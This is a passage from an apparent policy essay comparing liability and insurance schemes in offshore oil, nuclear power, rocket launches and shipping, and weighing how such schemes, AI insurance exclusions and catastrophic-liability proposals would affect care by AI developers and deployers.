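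Claimants have less control over the guarantee. After a default, the directors' decision is final, and they may require a release before paying anything. Outsiders cannot enforce the association's rules under the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act. The sum is also modest, probably still $250 million. *Offshore Pollution Liability Agreement Endorsement* (Fajimolu, 2025) highlights two changes from the November 2024 amendment, and neither concerns the amount. Transocean's civil penalties after Deepwater Horizon were four times as large, not counting compensation to victims.

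OPOL leaves the ordinary law in place, so a fisherman with losses above the limit could still sue the drilling contractor, which would then claim under the operator's indemnity. A 2013 EU directive goes further for environmental damage by making the holder of the oil licence solely responsible for paying to prevent and repair it. Public authorities enforce that duty, which does not cover a fisherman's lost income.

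For oil spills from tankers, an international convention directs victims' claims to the shipowner. The owner is liable without fault, with narrow exceptions such as acts of war, according to IOPC Funds (2025), the intergovernmental organisations that compensate victims when the owner's share runs out. In return, the owner can normally limit its liability, to about $6 million for the smallest tankers, but it must carry insurance. Gard's *Rule 38* explains that a shipowners' insurer that certifies this cover becomes directly liable to the victims, which leaves them better off than the Solomon Trader's owner was when its charterer went bankrupt.

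### Nuclear accidents

Nuclear law has relied since the 1950s on channelling, a rule that directs all claims from an accident to one firm. In Britain only the operator of a nuclear site can be liable for a radiation accident, as Lord Bingham noted in the Piper Alpha case. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 moves the cost to the operator without blocking claims against anyone else. A neighbour can still sue the company that made a faulty valve, but the reactor owner's cover pays the damages whichever firm a court holds liable.

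The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains that reactor owners must assume all liability for nuclear damages that courts award to the public. After a severe release, they must also waive most of their legal defences. Suppliers therefore do not each need to insure against a nuclear disaster, much as offshore contractors do not each need to insure a platform that the operator has already insured.

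Each reactor site carries $500 million of private liability insurance, the most that insurers will sell. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. If that may still not be enough, a court can add a 5% surcharge, which brings the total available to about $16.3 billion. The law provides nothing beyond that, so Congress would have to decide whether to pay more.

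If a supplier's defective valve caused an accident that did $4 billion of damage to the public, the site's insurer would pay $500 million, and the owners of the country's reactors would owe about $37 million per reactor. The law limits these payments to $24.7 million per reactor per year, so the owners would finish paying in the second year. Paying the maximum would take until the seventh year, which could delay compensation after the worst accidents.

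The private insurance worked well after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* describes adjusters advancing living expenses to families who had left their homes. The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages. They paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, though the last lawsuit did not end until 2003. No American accident has been large enough to draw on the layer of coverage that reactor owners share, so collecting payments for 95 reactors after a disaster remains untested.

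The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which damaged three reactors and caused more than $90 billion in harm to the public, suggests that the layers could run out. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the American limit for three reactors at one site would be $47.8 billion. Critics call the cap a subsidy because it relieves owners of part of the cost of accidents they might cause. Supporters answer that it gives victims a secure source of money, which an ordinary lawsuit might not provide, or not as quickly. Both sides can be right, because the cap costs victims nothing in an accident like Three Mile Island but could cost them tens of billions of dollars in one like Fukushima.

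The government also covers the contractors that run the Department of Energy's nuclear facilities, up to $16.6 billion per accident. The department can fine them for safety violations, and employees who knowingly break the rules can face criminal penalties. As in Judge Barbier's ruling on Transocean, another party pays the compensation, but the contractor is still liable for its own penalties.

### Rocket launches

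American launch companies must sign something close to a knock-for-knock clause to get a licence. Launch debris can hit people who have no part in the launch, and two space treaties make the launching country liable for damage abroad. Congress created the present system in 1988 partly for that reason, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025).

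Under the rules in eCFR's *Financial Responsibility*, the launch company, its customers and all their contractors waive claims against one another, regardless of fault, and each bears the harm to its own property and employees. If a customer's satellite catches fire and destroys the rocket and another customer's satellite, each firm bears its own loss. The waivers have an exception for wilful misconduct but none for gross negligence.

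Each firm must pass the waiver on to its own contractors and customers, and a firm that doesn't is responsible for the claims that result. For example, if a launch company doesn't get the waiver from a contractor who then sues a customer, the launch company must cover the customer against that claim.

None of this binds an outsider, such as a farmer whose barn is hit by debris. The launch company must therefore buy liability insurance that also protects its customers, the contractors and the government. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets the amount by estimating the greatest loss it can reasonably expect, leaving out any harm to the public that has less than a one in ten million chance of happening. It cannot require more than $500 million for claims by the public, or more than insurers will sell at a reasonable cost. The insurer cannot refuse to pay on the grounds that the launch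 company broke a condition of the policy or missed a premium, and it generally gives up its right to seek repayment from the other firms involved.

Above the insurance, the federal government can pay up to $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars, roughly $4 billion today. If the FAA requires $300 million of insurance and the public's claims come to $800 million, the insurer pays $300 million. The government could pay the other $500 million, but only if Congress approves a compensation plan and provides the money. The government does not pay for a firm's wilful misconduct. According to PolicyRisk, the cover applies only to licences whose complete applications arrive by 30 September 2028, so Congress has to keep renewing it.

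| Activity | Whom an injured outsider can claim from | Who pays | Up to what sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Sea oil production, under OPOL | The operator without proof of fault, or any firm liable under general law | The operator or its insurer, then other members if it defaults | $250 million per incident under the scheme |
| Oil tankers, under the international convention | The shipowner, or the insurer that certified its cover | The insurer, then international compensation funds | The owner's limit rises with the size of the ship, from about $6 million |
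| US nuclear power | Any liable firm, but the reactor owner's cover pays | The site's insurer, then all reactor owners | About $16.3 billion |
| US commercial launches | Any liable firm | The launch company's insurer, then the government if Congress agrees | Insurance of up to $500 million, then $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars |

### How shipowners' insurers enforce balanced contracts

Shipping insurers can refuse to cover a badly drafted contract on normal terms, though they cannot issue licences. The mutual clubs that insure shipowners' liabilities can do this because they share large claims with one another. Members of the International Group of P&I Clubs cover about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage, according to Intelligent Insurer's *International Group signs off reinsurance cover for 2026/27* (2025).

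Each club pays the first $10 million of a member's claim. All the clubs share the next $90 million, and together they buy reinsurance (insurance for insurers) for the $2.25 billion above that, according to West P&I's *Group Reinsurance Rates 2026/27*. Another $1 billion of cover applies above the reinsurance. The total is $3.35 billion per claim, according to Reinsurance News.

A shipowner that accepts a dangerous clause to win a job could therefore pass most of the cost to its competitors. To prevent this, the clubs share a claim from offshore work only if the contract meets common conditions. The contract generally has to follow knock-for-knock, and the shipowner has to keep its right under maritime law to limit its total liability.

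Skuld, one of the clubs, warns that contracts that only resemble knock-for-knock fall outside the shared cover. It quotes a clause under which the shipowner pays for injuries to the charterer's people up to $1 million per occurrence, and without limit if the shipowner's side was grossly negligent. Under a true knock-for-knock clause, the shipowner would pay nothing for those injuries. An owner that signs such a clause has to buy additional cover, which may not be available.

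Skuld's staff review several hundred offshore contracts a year, so a shipowner can learn what a clause will cost before signing it. Skuld's offshore policy terms (Skuld, 2024) also require customers to add or remove contract terms at the insurer's request. Skuld therefore has more power to make customers use the standard wording than BIMCO, which publishes it. An insurer can make it expensive to rewrite a standard form, while a publisher such as FIDIC can only complain when an employer rewrites one.

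The insurers' pressure has limits. Skuld reports that unmodified knock-for-knock clauses are becoming less common, because firms at every level try to push liability onto the firm below. Some charterers presumably have enough bargaining power to make the shipowner buy the extra cover. Under the clubs' rules, both sides can at least see what the change costs.

Even this much shared money can run short after a single accident, in an industry with more than a century of accident records. In March 2024 the container ship Dali lost power and brought down a bridge in Baltimore. According to Rosanes, in *MV Dali pushes P&I market into uncharted overspill territory*, the clubs now expect the claim to exceed $2.8 billion, and it has used up their ordinary reinsurance and reached the top layer for the first time. The insurers have since raised the limit.

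### Insurers retreat from AI

Insurers have been moving the other way on AI. In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for much of the American market, published a set of forms that insurers can attach to ordinary business policies to exclude losses from generative AI.

The broadest form, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury (such as defamation in an advertisement) if the claim arises from generative AI. Another form removes cover only for advertising injury. A third applies to claims that arise after a job is finished, and matters most to builders and other contractors. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) gives the example of a contractor that uses AI for a single estimate. If that estimate contributes to a later claim, the contractor could lose its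 cover even though people did the rest of the job.

Trades Coverage, a company that sells insurance, searched state filings and found 4,078 records of these exclusions across 49 states and the District of Columbia up to 31 July 2026. Of these, 2,369 were in force, compared with none in mid-2025. The figures count insurers' filings in each state, so they do not measure how many customers have the exclusion or have suffered an uncovered loss. The filings do show how fast a standard form can spread, since insurers began filing within a month of its release.

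American property and liability policies also exclude nuclear accidents, but Price-Anderson provides that cover instead. Similarly, when insurers began to exclude cyber losses from general policies, businesses could buy separate cyber policies. According to Rosanes, no insurer in the ordinary state-regulated market yet sells cover for what the AI exclusions leave out.

A firm's other policies may not cover the loss. Honigman's *The AI Insurance Gap and What It Means for Technology Contracts* explains that technology suppliers' professional liability cover often excludes false statements by a model and copyright infringement. That cover rarely protects a customer that only uses the technology, and cyber policies focus on stolen data and security failures. A hospital could ask to be added to the integrator's policy, but this would not help if the policy excludes the loss.

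These gaps weaken the indemnities in AI contracts. A small integrator that has promised its developer unlimited indemnity may have no insurance to back it, and a deployer that relies on the integrator's indemnity faces the same risk. Honigman advises customers to check the supplier's policy for AI exclusions, because a certificate of insurance does not show them.

Honigman reports that insurers have begun to sell stand-alone AI policies but few firms have bought them. In October 2026 the start-up Harbor raised $10 million to monitor companies' AI agents, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Like the shipping clubs, Harbor would influence how its customers behave before a loss. But $10 million is what a single club pays on one claim before the others contribute, so Harbor would need much larger backers to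 cover a serious accident.

### When one flaw reaches every customer

Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms for $1 million each, and each firm has a 1% chance of a total loss in a year. If the losses are unrelated, the insurer expects about 100 claims a year and will get between 80 and 120 in most years. It can collect $100 million in premiums plus a margin, hold some reserves for bad years, and almost never become insolvent.

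Now suppose all 10,000 firms use the same frontier model, and the only risk is a 1% chance each year that a hidden flaw harms them all at once. The average annual loss is still $100 million, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. Reserves built from ordinary premiums would not cover that, and the insurer's reinsurers would be exposed to the same flaw through other insurers' customers.

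The risk lies between these cases, because deployers use different models for different tasks and many will catch an error before it does harm. But Honigman reports that early AI failures have tended to come from system-wide errors, with few isolated malfunctions. An AI agent that many firms run with little supervision would bring the risk closer to the bad case.

An insurer can protect itself by limiting what it will pay for any one flaw. If the limit were $500 million and every customer in the example lost $1 million, each would receive $50,000. The policy would still be useful against an error in one customer's own set-up, but it would cover little of the loss from a flaw that affected every customer, which is the greatest threat to the group.

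Sharing claims among customers would not solve this. When a reactor fails, the owners of the other 94 can usually go on selling electricity and pay their share. If deployers that all depend on one model formed a pool, a flaw in that model could leave every member making a claim and none able to contribute. A pool of developers would be safer, since a flaw in one company's model need not exist in another's. But there are few frontier developers. If five had to raise the $15 billion that is spread across 95 reactors, each would owe $3 billion, possibly while customers were abandoning AI products in general.

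### Proposals to use the nuclear model for AI

Cristian Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes rules for frontier developers that borrow heavily from nuclear law. The rules would cover events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. The developer alone would be liable, regardless of fault, up to a cap. It would also have to carry insurance, because a firm that cannot pay for a disaster has less reason to prevent one. Trout expects insurers to study the risks, monitor developers and press for stricter regulation, but he does not propose insurance as a substitute for regulation.

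The proposal reverses one feature of Price-Anderson. Nuclear law protects the reactor's supplier and makes the firm that runs it pay. The same rule for AI would protect the developer and make the hospital or the integrator pay. Trout's version makes more sense for a closed model, because the developer keeps control of it and so is more like the plant's operator than the valve maker. The comparison fails once a developer has published a model's weights. Making the original developer solely liable for every copy would strongly discourage publication, which supporters of open release would consider a serious drawback and others might consider a benefit for the most dangerous models.

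If the developer alone is liable, a firm that connects an agent to a power grid without any safeguards could cause a catastrophe and owe the victims nothing. A statute could let the developer recover from a deployer that deliberately ignored the rules for use, and could leave smaller accidents to ordinary law. But each exception would revive the disputes over blame that channelling is meant to avoid. Trout's restriction to catastrophes reduces this problem, though lawyers would then dispute whether an event "easily could have" been catastrophic.

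Another objection is that insurers cannot price a disaster that has never happened. They had the same difficulty with reactors in 1957, and Congress responded by requiring only as much insurance as the market would sell and providing government cover above that amount. This settled who would pay, but insurers still lacked the knowledge to price the risk. If they guess, they may charge a careful developer as much as a reckless one. Pricing is probably harder for frontier models, which change more from year to year than reactors do.

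Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) relies less on a ceiling. It would make developers of dangerous systems strictly liable and require insurance that rises with the potential harm. Courts would award punitive damages when a smaller accident revealed the risk of one too large to insure. If an AI system caused $10 million of harm in circumstances that could have caused $100 billion, the developer would pay for part of the larger risk while it was still solvent.

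This avoids the main weakness of a capped scheme, in which the developer has no further financial stake once losses pass the limit. But judges or juries would have to estimate the probability and size of a disaster that did not occur, and American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. Weil accepts that the law would have to change. His method also depends on smaller accidents happening before a catastrophe, because a developer whose first serious failure is the catastrophe would not have paid these damages beforehand.

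Trout takes up that last case in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024). He proposes that the government insure developers against the extreme risks and charge each an advance fee based on a survey of experts, including the developers. The survey would reward honest answers, and part of the fees would pay for safety research. Experts disagree widely about these risks, so the fee would depend heavily on whom the government asked. Developers would still have to pay something for the risk before an accident, which neither a liability cap nor a lawsuit can guarantee.

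Any of these schemes would also need a rule for small developers. Price-Anderson exempts reactors below 100 megawatts from sharing other owners' losses. A plant with six small reactors might carry only $74 million of insurance, with the government covering the rest of the public's losses up to $560 million. A similar exemption for AI would help new firms compete, but a small company can cheaply adapt a powerful open model, so a threshold based on company size could exempt some companies that pose a danger.

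## Whether these arrangements weaken or strengthen care

A firm that can pass the cost of an accident to someone else has less reason to spend on preventing one, a problem economists call moral hazard. Defenders of the industrial clauses reply that the firm that takes on the cost will insist on safety and pay for it.

### A $1 million safeguard

As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer can spend $1 million on a safeguard that cuts the chance of its model causing an incident from 4% to 1%. The incident would cost the firms using the model $100 million. The safeguard reduces the expected loss (the size of the loss multiplied by its probability) from $4 million to $1 million, a saving of $3 million. But the developer may find the safeguard worth buying under one contract and not under another.

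| Who bears the loss | What the safeguard saves that firm | Will that firm pay $1 million for it? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer bears all $100 million | $3 million | Yes |
| The developer bears $20 million | $0.6 million | No |
| One deployer bears the other $80 million | $2.4 million | Yes, if the developer will install it |
| 50 deployers bear $2 million each | $0.06 million each | No |

The developer buys the safeguard unprompted only if it bears at least $33.3 million of the loss. Caps based on a year's fees usually leave the developer bearing far less. If each of the 50 deployers could recover at most $100,000, the developer's total exposure would be $5 million, and the safeguard would save it $150,000.

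With one deployer, the low cap may do no harm, because the deployer can offer the developer $500,000 towards the safeguard. The developer then pays the other $500,000 to save $600,000, and the deployer pays $500,000 to save $2.4 million. This is an example of the Coase theorem, which holds that if bargaining is easy, the parties will agree on every precaution worth taking, whoever initially bears the loss.

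Fifty deployers find it much harder to buy the safeguard together. If each contributed $20,000, they could pay for it and each come out $40,000 ahead. But a deployer that refuses to contribute gets the same protection free, so each has a reason to wait for the others.

The developer can avoid this problem by installing the safeguard itself and adding $20,000 to everyone's price. Customers will accept the increase if they can tell that the safeguard exists and works. If they can't, a rival that leaves it out can charge less for a model that looks just as safe. Whether a low cap reduces care therefore depends heavily on what customers can check.

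### Why firms may not bargain for safety

A developer whose customers cannot inspect its safeguards could promise to pay for any damage. Customers would then not need to check the safeguards, because a developer that pays for accidents has its own financial reason to maintain them. Choi and Spier (2014), in *Should Consumers be Permitted to Waive Products Liability*, explain why competing sellers may still promise too little. In their model, customers differ in how likely they are to have an accident, and sellers prefer the safer ones.

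Suppose a seller promises $100,000 for each accident. Half its customers have a 1% chance of an accident and half have a 3% chance, so the promise costs the seller an average of $2,000 per customer, which it adds to the price. The safer customers are paying $2,000 for cover worth $1,000 to them. A rival can win them by dropping the promise and cutting the price by $1,500. The first seller keeps the riskier customers and has to charge more or promise less. As sellers compete in this way, they promise less compensation, which gives them less reason to make the product safe. Choi and Spier conclude that society can be better off if the law makes sellers liable for some of the uncovered losses and doesn't let customers waive that liability.

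Businesses that use AI models differ in risk at least as much as consumers do. If only one developer covered losses from wrong answers, it would probably attract hospitals and lose firms that only use AI to draft emails. But it could charge by type of use if it could tell the uses apart. The economic model also assumes a competitive market, and only a few firms sell frontier AI models.

Sometimes the deployer could also have prevented the incident, for example by having someone check each output. If either party's precaution is enough, paying for both wastes money, so the usual advice to courts is to put the loss on whichever party could have prevented it more cheaply. *Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) shows that this rule can leave both parties taking too little care. Each knows its own costs but not the other's, so neither can predict whom a court will blame. A party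 that takes care pays for it alone but lowers the chance of liability for both, so each has some reason to leave the job to the other.

Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa prefer regulation, because a fine for breaking a safety rule applies whether or not an accident follows. They acknowledge that they assume an ideal regulator, and real regulators may fall short of that. Their analysis also mostly concerns strangers with no time to talk, such as the crews of two barges about to collide. A developer and a deployer have a contract that can specify which of them does the checking. A standard form that did this could improve care even if it left the division of losses unchanged.

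Accidents also depend on how much of a risky activity takes place. A careful driver who covers 10,000 miles a year will have about ten times as many accidents as an equally careful one who covers 1,000. Courts can judge whether someone drove carefully but can seldom judge how much they should have driven, so whoever pays for accidents that happen without carelessness has the main incentive to do less. A developer that pays for none of these accidents has little financial reason to refuse a customer with a dangerous use, however careful its engineers are.

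*Sharing Residual Liability* (Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi, 2016) finds that sharing such losses need not make the parties less careful, contrary to what economists long thought. If they share a loss only when both have taken proper care, a careless party loses the benefit of sharing. The shipping clubs' formula comes fairly close to this, because its equal split does not apply when there is clear evidence of one side's neglect. Knock-for-knock does not come close, because a careless firm keeps its protection.

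### Harm to people outside the contract

Even firms that bargain perfectly with one another have no reason to count harm they will never pay for. Suppose the safeguard costs $4 million instead of $1 million, and the incident would also do $50 million of harm to outsiders who cannot recover it. The safeguard saves the firms only $3 million, so they decline it, although it saves $4.5 million when the outsiders' losses are included.

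Parchomovsky and Stavang make a similar argument about offshore oil. Knock-for-knock saves the industry money, but a contractor that will not pay for a burned platform may do less to prevent fires, and a fire that destroys a platform can also pollute a coast. Outsiders can still sue, which preserves some of the incentive to take care. But a careless contractor pays for much less than the harm it caused, because the contract exempts it from paying for its partners' losses.

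Whether this matters depends on how closely the risk to the other firm is tied to the risk to the public, as Noussia and Bolourian explain in summarizing the argument. If a crane can drop containers only on equipment that another contractor owns and has insured, the clause endangers nobody else. But a single blowout can kill the crew and pollute the sea.

The indemnities can also shift outsiders' claims to the better insured party, such as the operator of a rig, as Lando points out in *On knock-for-knock clauses and their optimal regulation*. Transocean's indemnity from BP worked this way. The contractor then has less reason to protect outsiders, while the operator has more reason to supervise the contractor, though how well it can do so depends on how much of the contractor's work it can see.

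Parchomovsky and Stavang identify four checks that might make up for the lost incentive, according to Ellen Bublick's 2013 review of an early version of their paper for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship:

- Contracts can leave firms liable for intentional harm and some other kinds. This covers only the worst conduct, and the parties often argue over where the boundary lies.
- Contracts and insurance policies can make a firm bear the first part of a loss, called a deductible, or require particular precautions. In the example, a $10 million deductible would give the developer only $300,000 of benefit from the $1 million safeguard. Requiring the safeguard itself would work better, provided someone checks that it is there.
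- Regulators can set safety rules and punish firms that break them, and American courts will not let an indemnity cover some of those penalties.
- Firms that expect to work together again have a reputation to protect. This is worth less to a firm that is close to bankruptcy or on its last job.

Bublick notes that Parchomovsky and Stavang do not assume these checks are enough. They also do not accept the usual defence that oil companies are sophisticated enough to look after themselves, because many of the people at risk never signed the contracts. They raise the possibility that the clauses contributed to accidents like Deepwater Horizon, but do not claim to have shown this.

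*Contracting around tort defaults* (Parchomovsky, 2017) concludes that knock-for-knock benefits society only under narrow conditions that the oil industry is unlikely to meet. It proposes banning the clauses in developing countries and tolerating them, if at all, in developed ones, where the savings are largest and the public risk is arguably manageable. The argument is theoretical and doesn't measure either the savings or the extra accidents it weighs against them, so a reader who thinks the extra accidents are few could accept the reasoning and still favor keeping the clauses.

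An offshore contractor's crew and equipment are usually in the same place as the operator's, so a careless contractor endangers its own people too. This check on carelessness deserves more weight than it gets. Transocean lost its rig in the Deepwater Horizon blowout, and nine of the eleven people killed were its employees. An AI developer usually lacks this check because its staff and offices are rarely near the harm its model causes.

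### What the industry says it gains

Defenders of knock-for-knock claim three benefits besides fewer lawsuits: faster compensation, cheaper insurance and more openness after accidents.

Noussia and Bolourian write that settling liability in advance gets money to injured people sooner. This is plausible when each firm would otherwise wait for the other to pay. But Piper Alpha shows that an indemnity clause is not essential to quick payment. Most of the families had their settlements years before the courts decided what the indemnities meant, because one firm agreed to pay first.

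The insurance argument is stronger, because insurance costs much more than the claims it pays. Franzoni (2025), in *Efficient liability law with costly insurance*, reports that insurers often charge 30% to 40% on top of expected claims. Ten contractors insuring the same platform would pay that charge ten times. But Franzoni also argues from his model that negligence law should demand more care when insurance is expensive and people dislike risk, because preventing a loss is then worth more than its expected cost. Cheaper insurance and stronger precautions are therefore separate goals, and a clause can advance one without the other.

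The claim about openness matters most for safety. According to the Shipowners' Club, firms can share more documents after an accident if they do not fear the documents will be used against them in a claim. Bracewell adds that they can work together to prevent a similar accident instead of defending their positions. Both sources have an interest in the clauses, the Shipowners' Club as an insurer and Bracewell as a law firm that advises on them, and neither offers figures. But the mechanism is plausible, because a company's lawyers will usually tell it to say little while a $200 million claim is pending.

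Experience in aviation supports part of the claim. In 1997 American airlines and their regulator began a programme that lets staff report their own departures from procedure in return for lenient treatment. *Regulation under Uncertainty* (Sabel, Herrigel and Kristensen, 2015) describes how a committee drawn from the airline, the regulator and the employee's union decides what to correct. Managers would almost certainly never have seen most of these lapses otherwise. However, the programme protects employees only because they report, whereas a knock-for-knock clause protects a firm whether or not it reports anything.

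Norway's record is harder for defenders of knock-for-knock to explain. The clauses are common in its offshore contracts, and its safety regulator is well regarded. Yet Sabel and colleagues trace two near-disasters on Norwegian fields, at Snorre A in 2004 and Gullfaks C in May 2010, to similar failures to manage information, both inside the operating company and between it and its suppliers. At Gullfaks, gas rose to the platform during work on a well, and only a favourable wind dispersed it. The industry has since built up a system for sharing incident reports, but it is voluntary and firms decide for themselves whether to respond. The two cases suggest that freedom from claims was not enough to make firms tell one another what they needed to know. They do not show that the clauses failed, because reporting might have been worse under a fault rule.

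### The dispute over gross negligence

Operators who add a carve-out for gross negligence or wilful misconduct usually say it keeps contractors accountable. Haynes Boone, a law firm with an offshore practice, criticised these carve-outs in February 2026, mainly on the grounds that contractors cannot insure the risk. Contractors do not normally buy cover for the operator's platform or for a blowout, and standard liability policies exclude wilful misconduct and may exclude gross negligence. A contractor often cannot pass the carve-out down to its subcontractors either.

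Haynes Boone also argues that carve-outs damage safety, because after a serious accident the operator has a reason to prove that the contractor was grossly negligent, so the contractor becomes defensive and its staff may report less. The firm recommends defining the terms clearly, limiting them to the conduct of senior staff, capping the resulting liability, consulting insurers while drafting, and investing jointly in training and incident reviews. It bases its critique on experience and reasoning, without accident data, and its lawyers work in a field that depends on the clauses. Its point about insurance is easier to accept than its point about reporting, because anyone can check what a policy excludes.

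Whether the developer installs the $1 million safeguard can depend on how likely it thinks a court is to find gross negligence. Suppose the developer owes nothing for an incident unless a court finds it grossly negligent, in which case it owes the full $100 million. Suppose also that installing the safeguard would rule out such a finding. Without the safeguard, the developer's expected liability is $4 million multiplied by the chance that a court would call the omission gross negligence. If the developer puts that chance at 25%, its expected liability is $1 million, the same as the price of the safeguard. If it puts the chance at 10%, its expected liability is only $400,000, so it leaves the safeguard out.

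A vague definition can therefore weaken or strengthen care, depending on how a firm guesses a judge would rule. A definition that named the safeguard would remove that uncertainty. Haynes Boone's idea of limiting the carve-out to senior staff would do little harm here, since senior managers decide whether to spend the $1 million. Its proposed cap could do more harm, because if the cap were $20 million, the developer would expect to pay at most $800,000 and would not buy the $1 million safeguard even if it were certain to lose in court.

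Parchomovsky and Stavang count liability for the worst conduct as one of the four checks, so by their account removing every carve-out would make the clauses more dangerous. Keeping a carve-out for liability that can't be insured also has a drawback, because a contractor that owes $100 million but has only $10 million can pay only $10 million, and the other $90 million does not deter it.

### What accident data show

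No published study appears to isolate the effect of knock-for-knock clauses on accidents. Cavaleri (2017), in *The validity of knock-for-knock clauses in comparative perspective*, compared English and Nordic law and concluded that research was still needed on how well other mechanisms replace the deterrent effect of liability. The available evidence comes from offshore records, which cannot show whether the clauses affect accidents, and from two other activities, where the evidence comes closer to showing this.

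#### Offshore records

In principle, someone could compare accident rates before and after operators began adding carve-outs. The National Academies' *Available Empirical Indicators of Offshore Industry Risk Profile* (2023) reports an annual average of 3 deaths, 211 injuries and 20 oil spills of a barrel or more in American waters between 2009 and 2021. Reported injuries fell from 239 in 2009 to 164 in 2021, while lifting accidents rose from 185 to 259. Losses of well control, the kind of event that destroyed the Deepwater Horizon, numbered 3 in 2009, 9 in 2013, none in 2017 and 4 in 2021.

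We can learn almost nothing about contracts from these numbers, which don't include the terms that applied on each rig. The 2010 spill and the 2014 fall in oil prices prompted the carve-outs, but the spill also led to new safety rules, and the price fall reduced drilling. The shift in contracts has no clear starting date either, since Chambers (2012) was already describing a growing tendency to depart from knock-for-knock. And companies reported working hours inconsistently before 2010, so nobody can calculate reliable injury rates for that period.

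Injury rates do not predict disasters. The National Academies list a series of catastrophes ending in 1989, none for the next 20 years, then one off Australia in 2009 and another in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010. If a type of clause increased the frequency of disasters from one every 20 years to one every 15, researchers would need many decades of records to detect the change.

#### No-fault motor insurance

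American road accidents provide far more data. Massachusetts introduced no-fault motor insurance in 1971, and 16 states had it by 1975. Drivers in these states buy insurance for their own injuries, which pays regardless of who caused the crash, and most of the states restrict drivers' right to sue one another. In effect, the state imposes a partial knock-for-knock rule on every driver.

Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, compared all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998. Most states that adopted no-fault made insurance compulsory at the same time, so Cohen and Dehejia separated the effects of the two changes, partly by studying compulsory insurance in places and years without no-fault. They estimated that limiting liability through no-fault raised traffic deaths by about 6%.

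They also found that deaths rose when compulsory insurance reduced the number of uninsured drivers, which suggests that people drive less carefully once an insurer will pay. *On the road again* similarly reports that, between 1982 and 2006, states that raised the minimum cover drivers had to buy tended to have higher death rates afterwards, though other differences between the states may explain some of this association.

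Research on no-fault has produced mixed results. A 1982 study found that it increased deaths, a 1986 study using the same method and more years of data found the opposite, and two others found no significant effect. Cohen and Dehejia attribute the disagreement to earlier researchers not separating no-fault from compulsory insurance. Studies of Quebec, Australia and New Zealand also found more deaths under no-fault. On balance, this evidence suggests that reducing liability reduces care, but less conclusively than the 6% figure implies.

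The road evidence is a reasonable guide to whether limiting lawsuits weakens care in industry, but a poor guide to how much. A careless driver may be killed, which should be a far stronger reason for care than a lawsuit, yet limiting lawsuits still seems to have mattered. That should worry defenders of knock-for-knock. But drivers don't choose whom they collide with, whereas an operator can inspect a contractor, write safety requirements into the contract and refuse to hire it again.

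#### Small drillers in Texas

Bankruptcy caps the liability of a firm with few assets, because the firm can leave whatever it can't cover unpaid. Economists call such a firm "judgment-proof". A driller with $20 million in assets that faces a $100 million loss has the same incentive to take care as the developer that bears $20 million of a loss that size.

In 2001 Texas required oil and gas drillers to buy insurance for damage beyond what they could pay themselves. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the change to test whether small firms had been risking damage they could not pay for. He compared them with large drillers, which already had enough assets to be held liable and so should have reacted little. The comparison helps rule out other causes, such as oil prices, that affected both groups.

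*Risky business* (American Economic Association, 2019) charts violations of water protection rules in the two years before and the two years after the law. Violations by small drillers fell noticeably, while those by large drillers did not change. This was partly because of better practice, but also because many small firms cut production and those with the worst environmental records left the market. Most of the lost output moved to larger firms with better records, and some high-cost drilling stopped.

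This is the best evidence available that exposure to loss changes how industrial firms behave. But it concerns bankruptcy, and no driller in the study had transferred its liability by contract. It also measures violations of water rules, which are more frequent and less serious than catastrophes.

The Texas result seems to conflict with the road studies, where more insurance meant less care. The results probably differ because small drillers in Texas had been escaping the cost of their own accidents, and insurers then charged them according to their finances and safety history. In the $1 million example, an insurer that covered the other $80 million and could see the safeguard would cut the premium by $2.4 million once the firm installed it. An insurer that could not see it would charge the same either way, so the insurance would weaken care.

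Companies can also move risk to firms that cannot pay. Large American oil and gas companies tend to transfer low-value wells to smaller, less profitable ones, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks* (2026). A rich AI developer does the same by contract when it takes an uncapped indemnity from a small integrator. The developer may then stop treating the risk as its own, even though it is the firm most able to prevent a disaster.

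In *Deepwater Drilling*, Cohen, Gottlieb and colleagues (2011) expected something like the Texas result. They warned that raising the legal cap on liability for oil spills would do little to make small firms safer unless the law also made them prove they could pay. They preferred capping liability for each well at the worst harm it could do and requiring insurance up to that amount. They also argued that a company that bears the full loss can still skimp on safety if its managers earn bonuses for finishing early and leave before anything goes wrong. In the example, the developer would save $3 million by spending $1 million, but the executive who controls the budget may be judged on this year's costs. Inspection by a regulator or an insurer helps with this problem in a way that liability alone does not.

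### A model of an AI supplier and a doctor

Economists have begun to apply this reasoning to AI. Luan, Singh and Dai (2026), in *AI Model Design and Physician Liability*, study a case in which the law puts liability on the user. A 2024 American rule bars healthcare providers that receive federal money from discriminating through the software they use to make clinical decisions. The government said providers are not liable for software they did not develop but may be liable for decisions they base on it. The rule remained in force in October 2026, although the administration has told agencies to give such cases low priority.

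In the model, an AI firm first decides how accurate to make its tool for each of two groups of patients. Improving accuracy costs more for the disadvantaged group because there is less data about it. A doctor who knows both accuracy figures then decides, patient by patient, whether to consult the tool and whether to follow its advice. She chooses between two treatments, only one of which will work. She incurs a legal cost if the tool is less accurate for the disadvantaged group and she follows wrong advice about a patient in that group.

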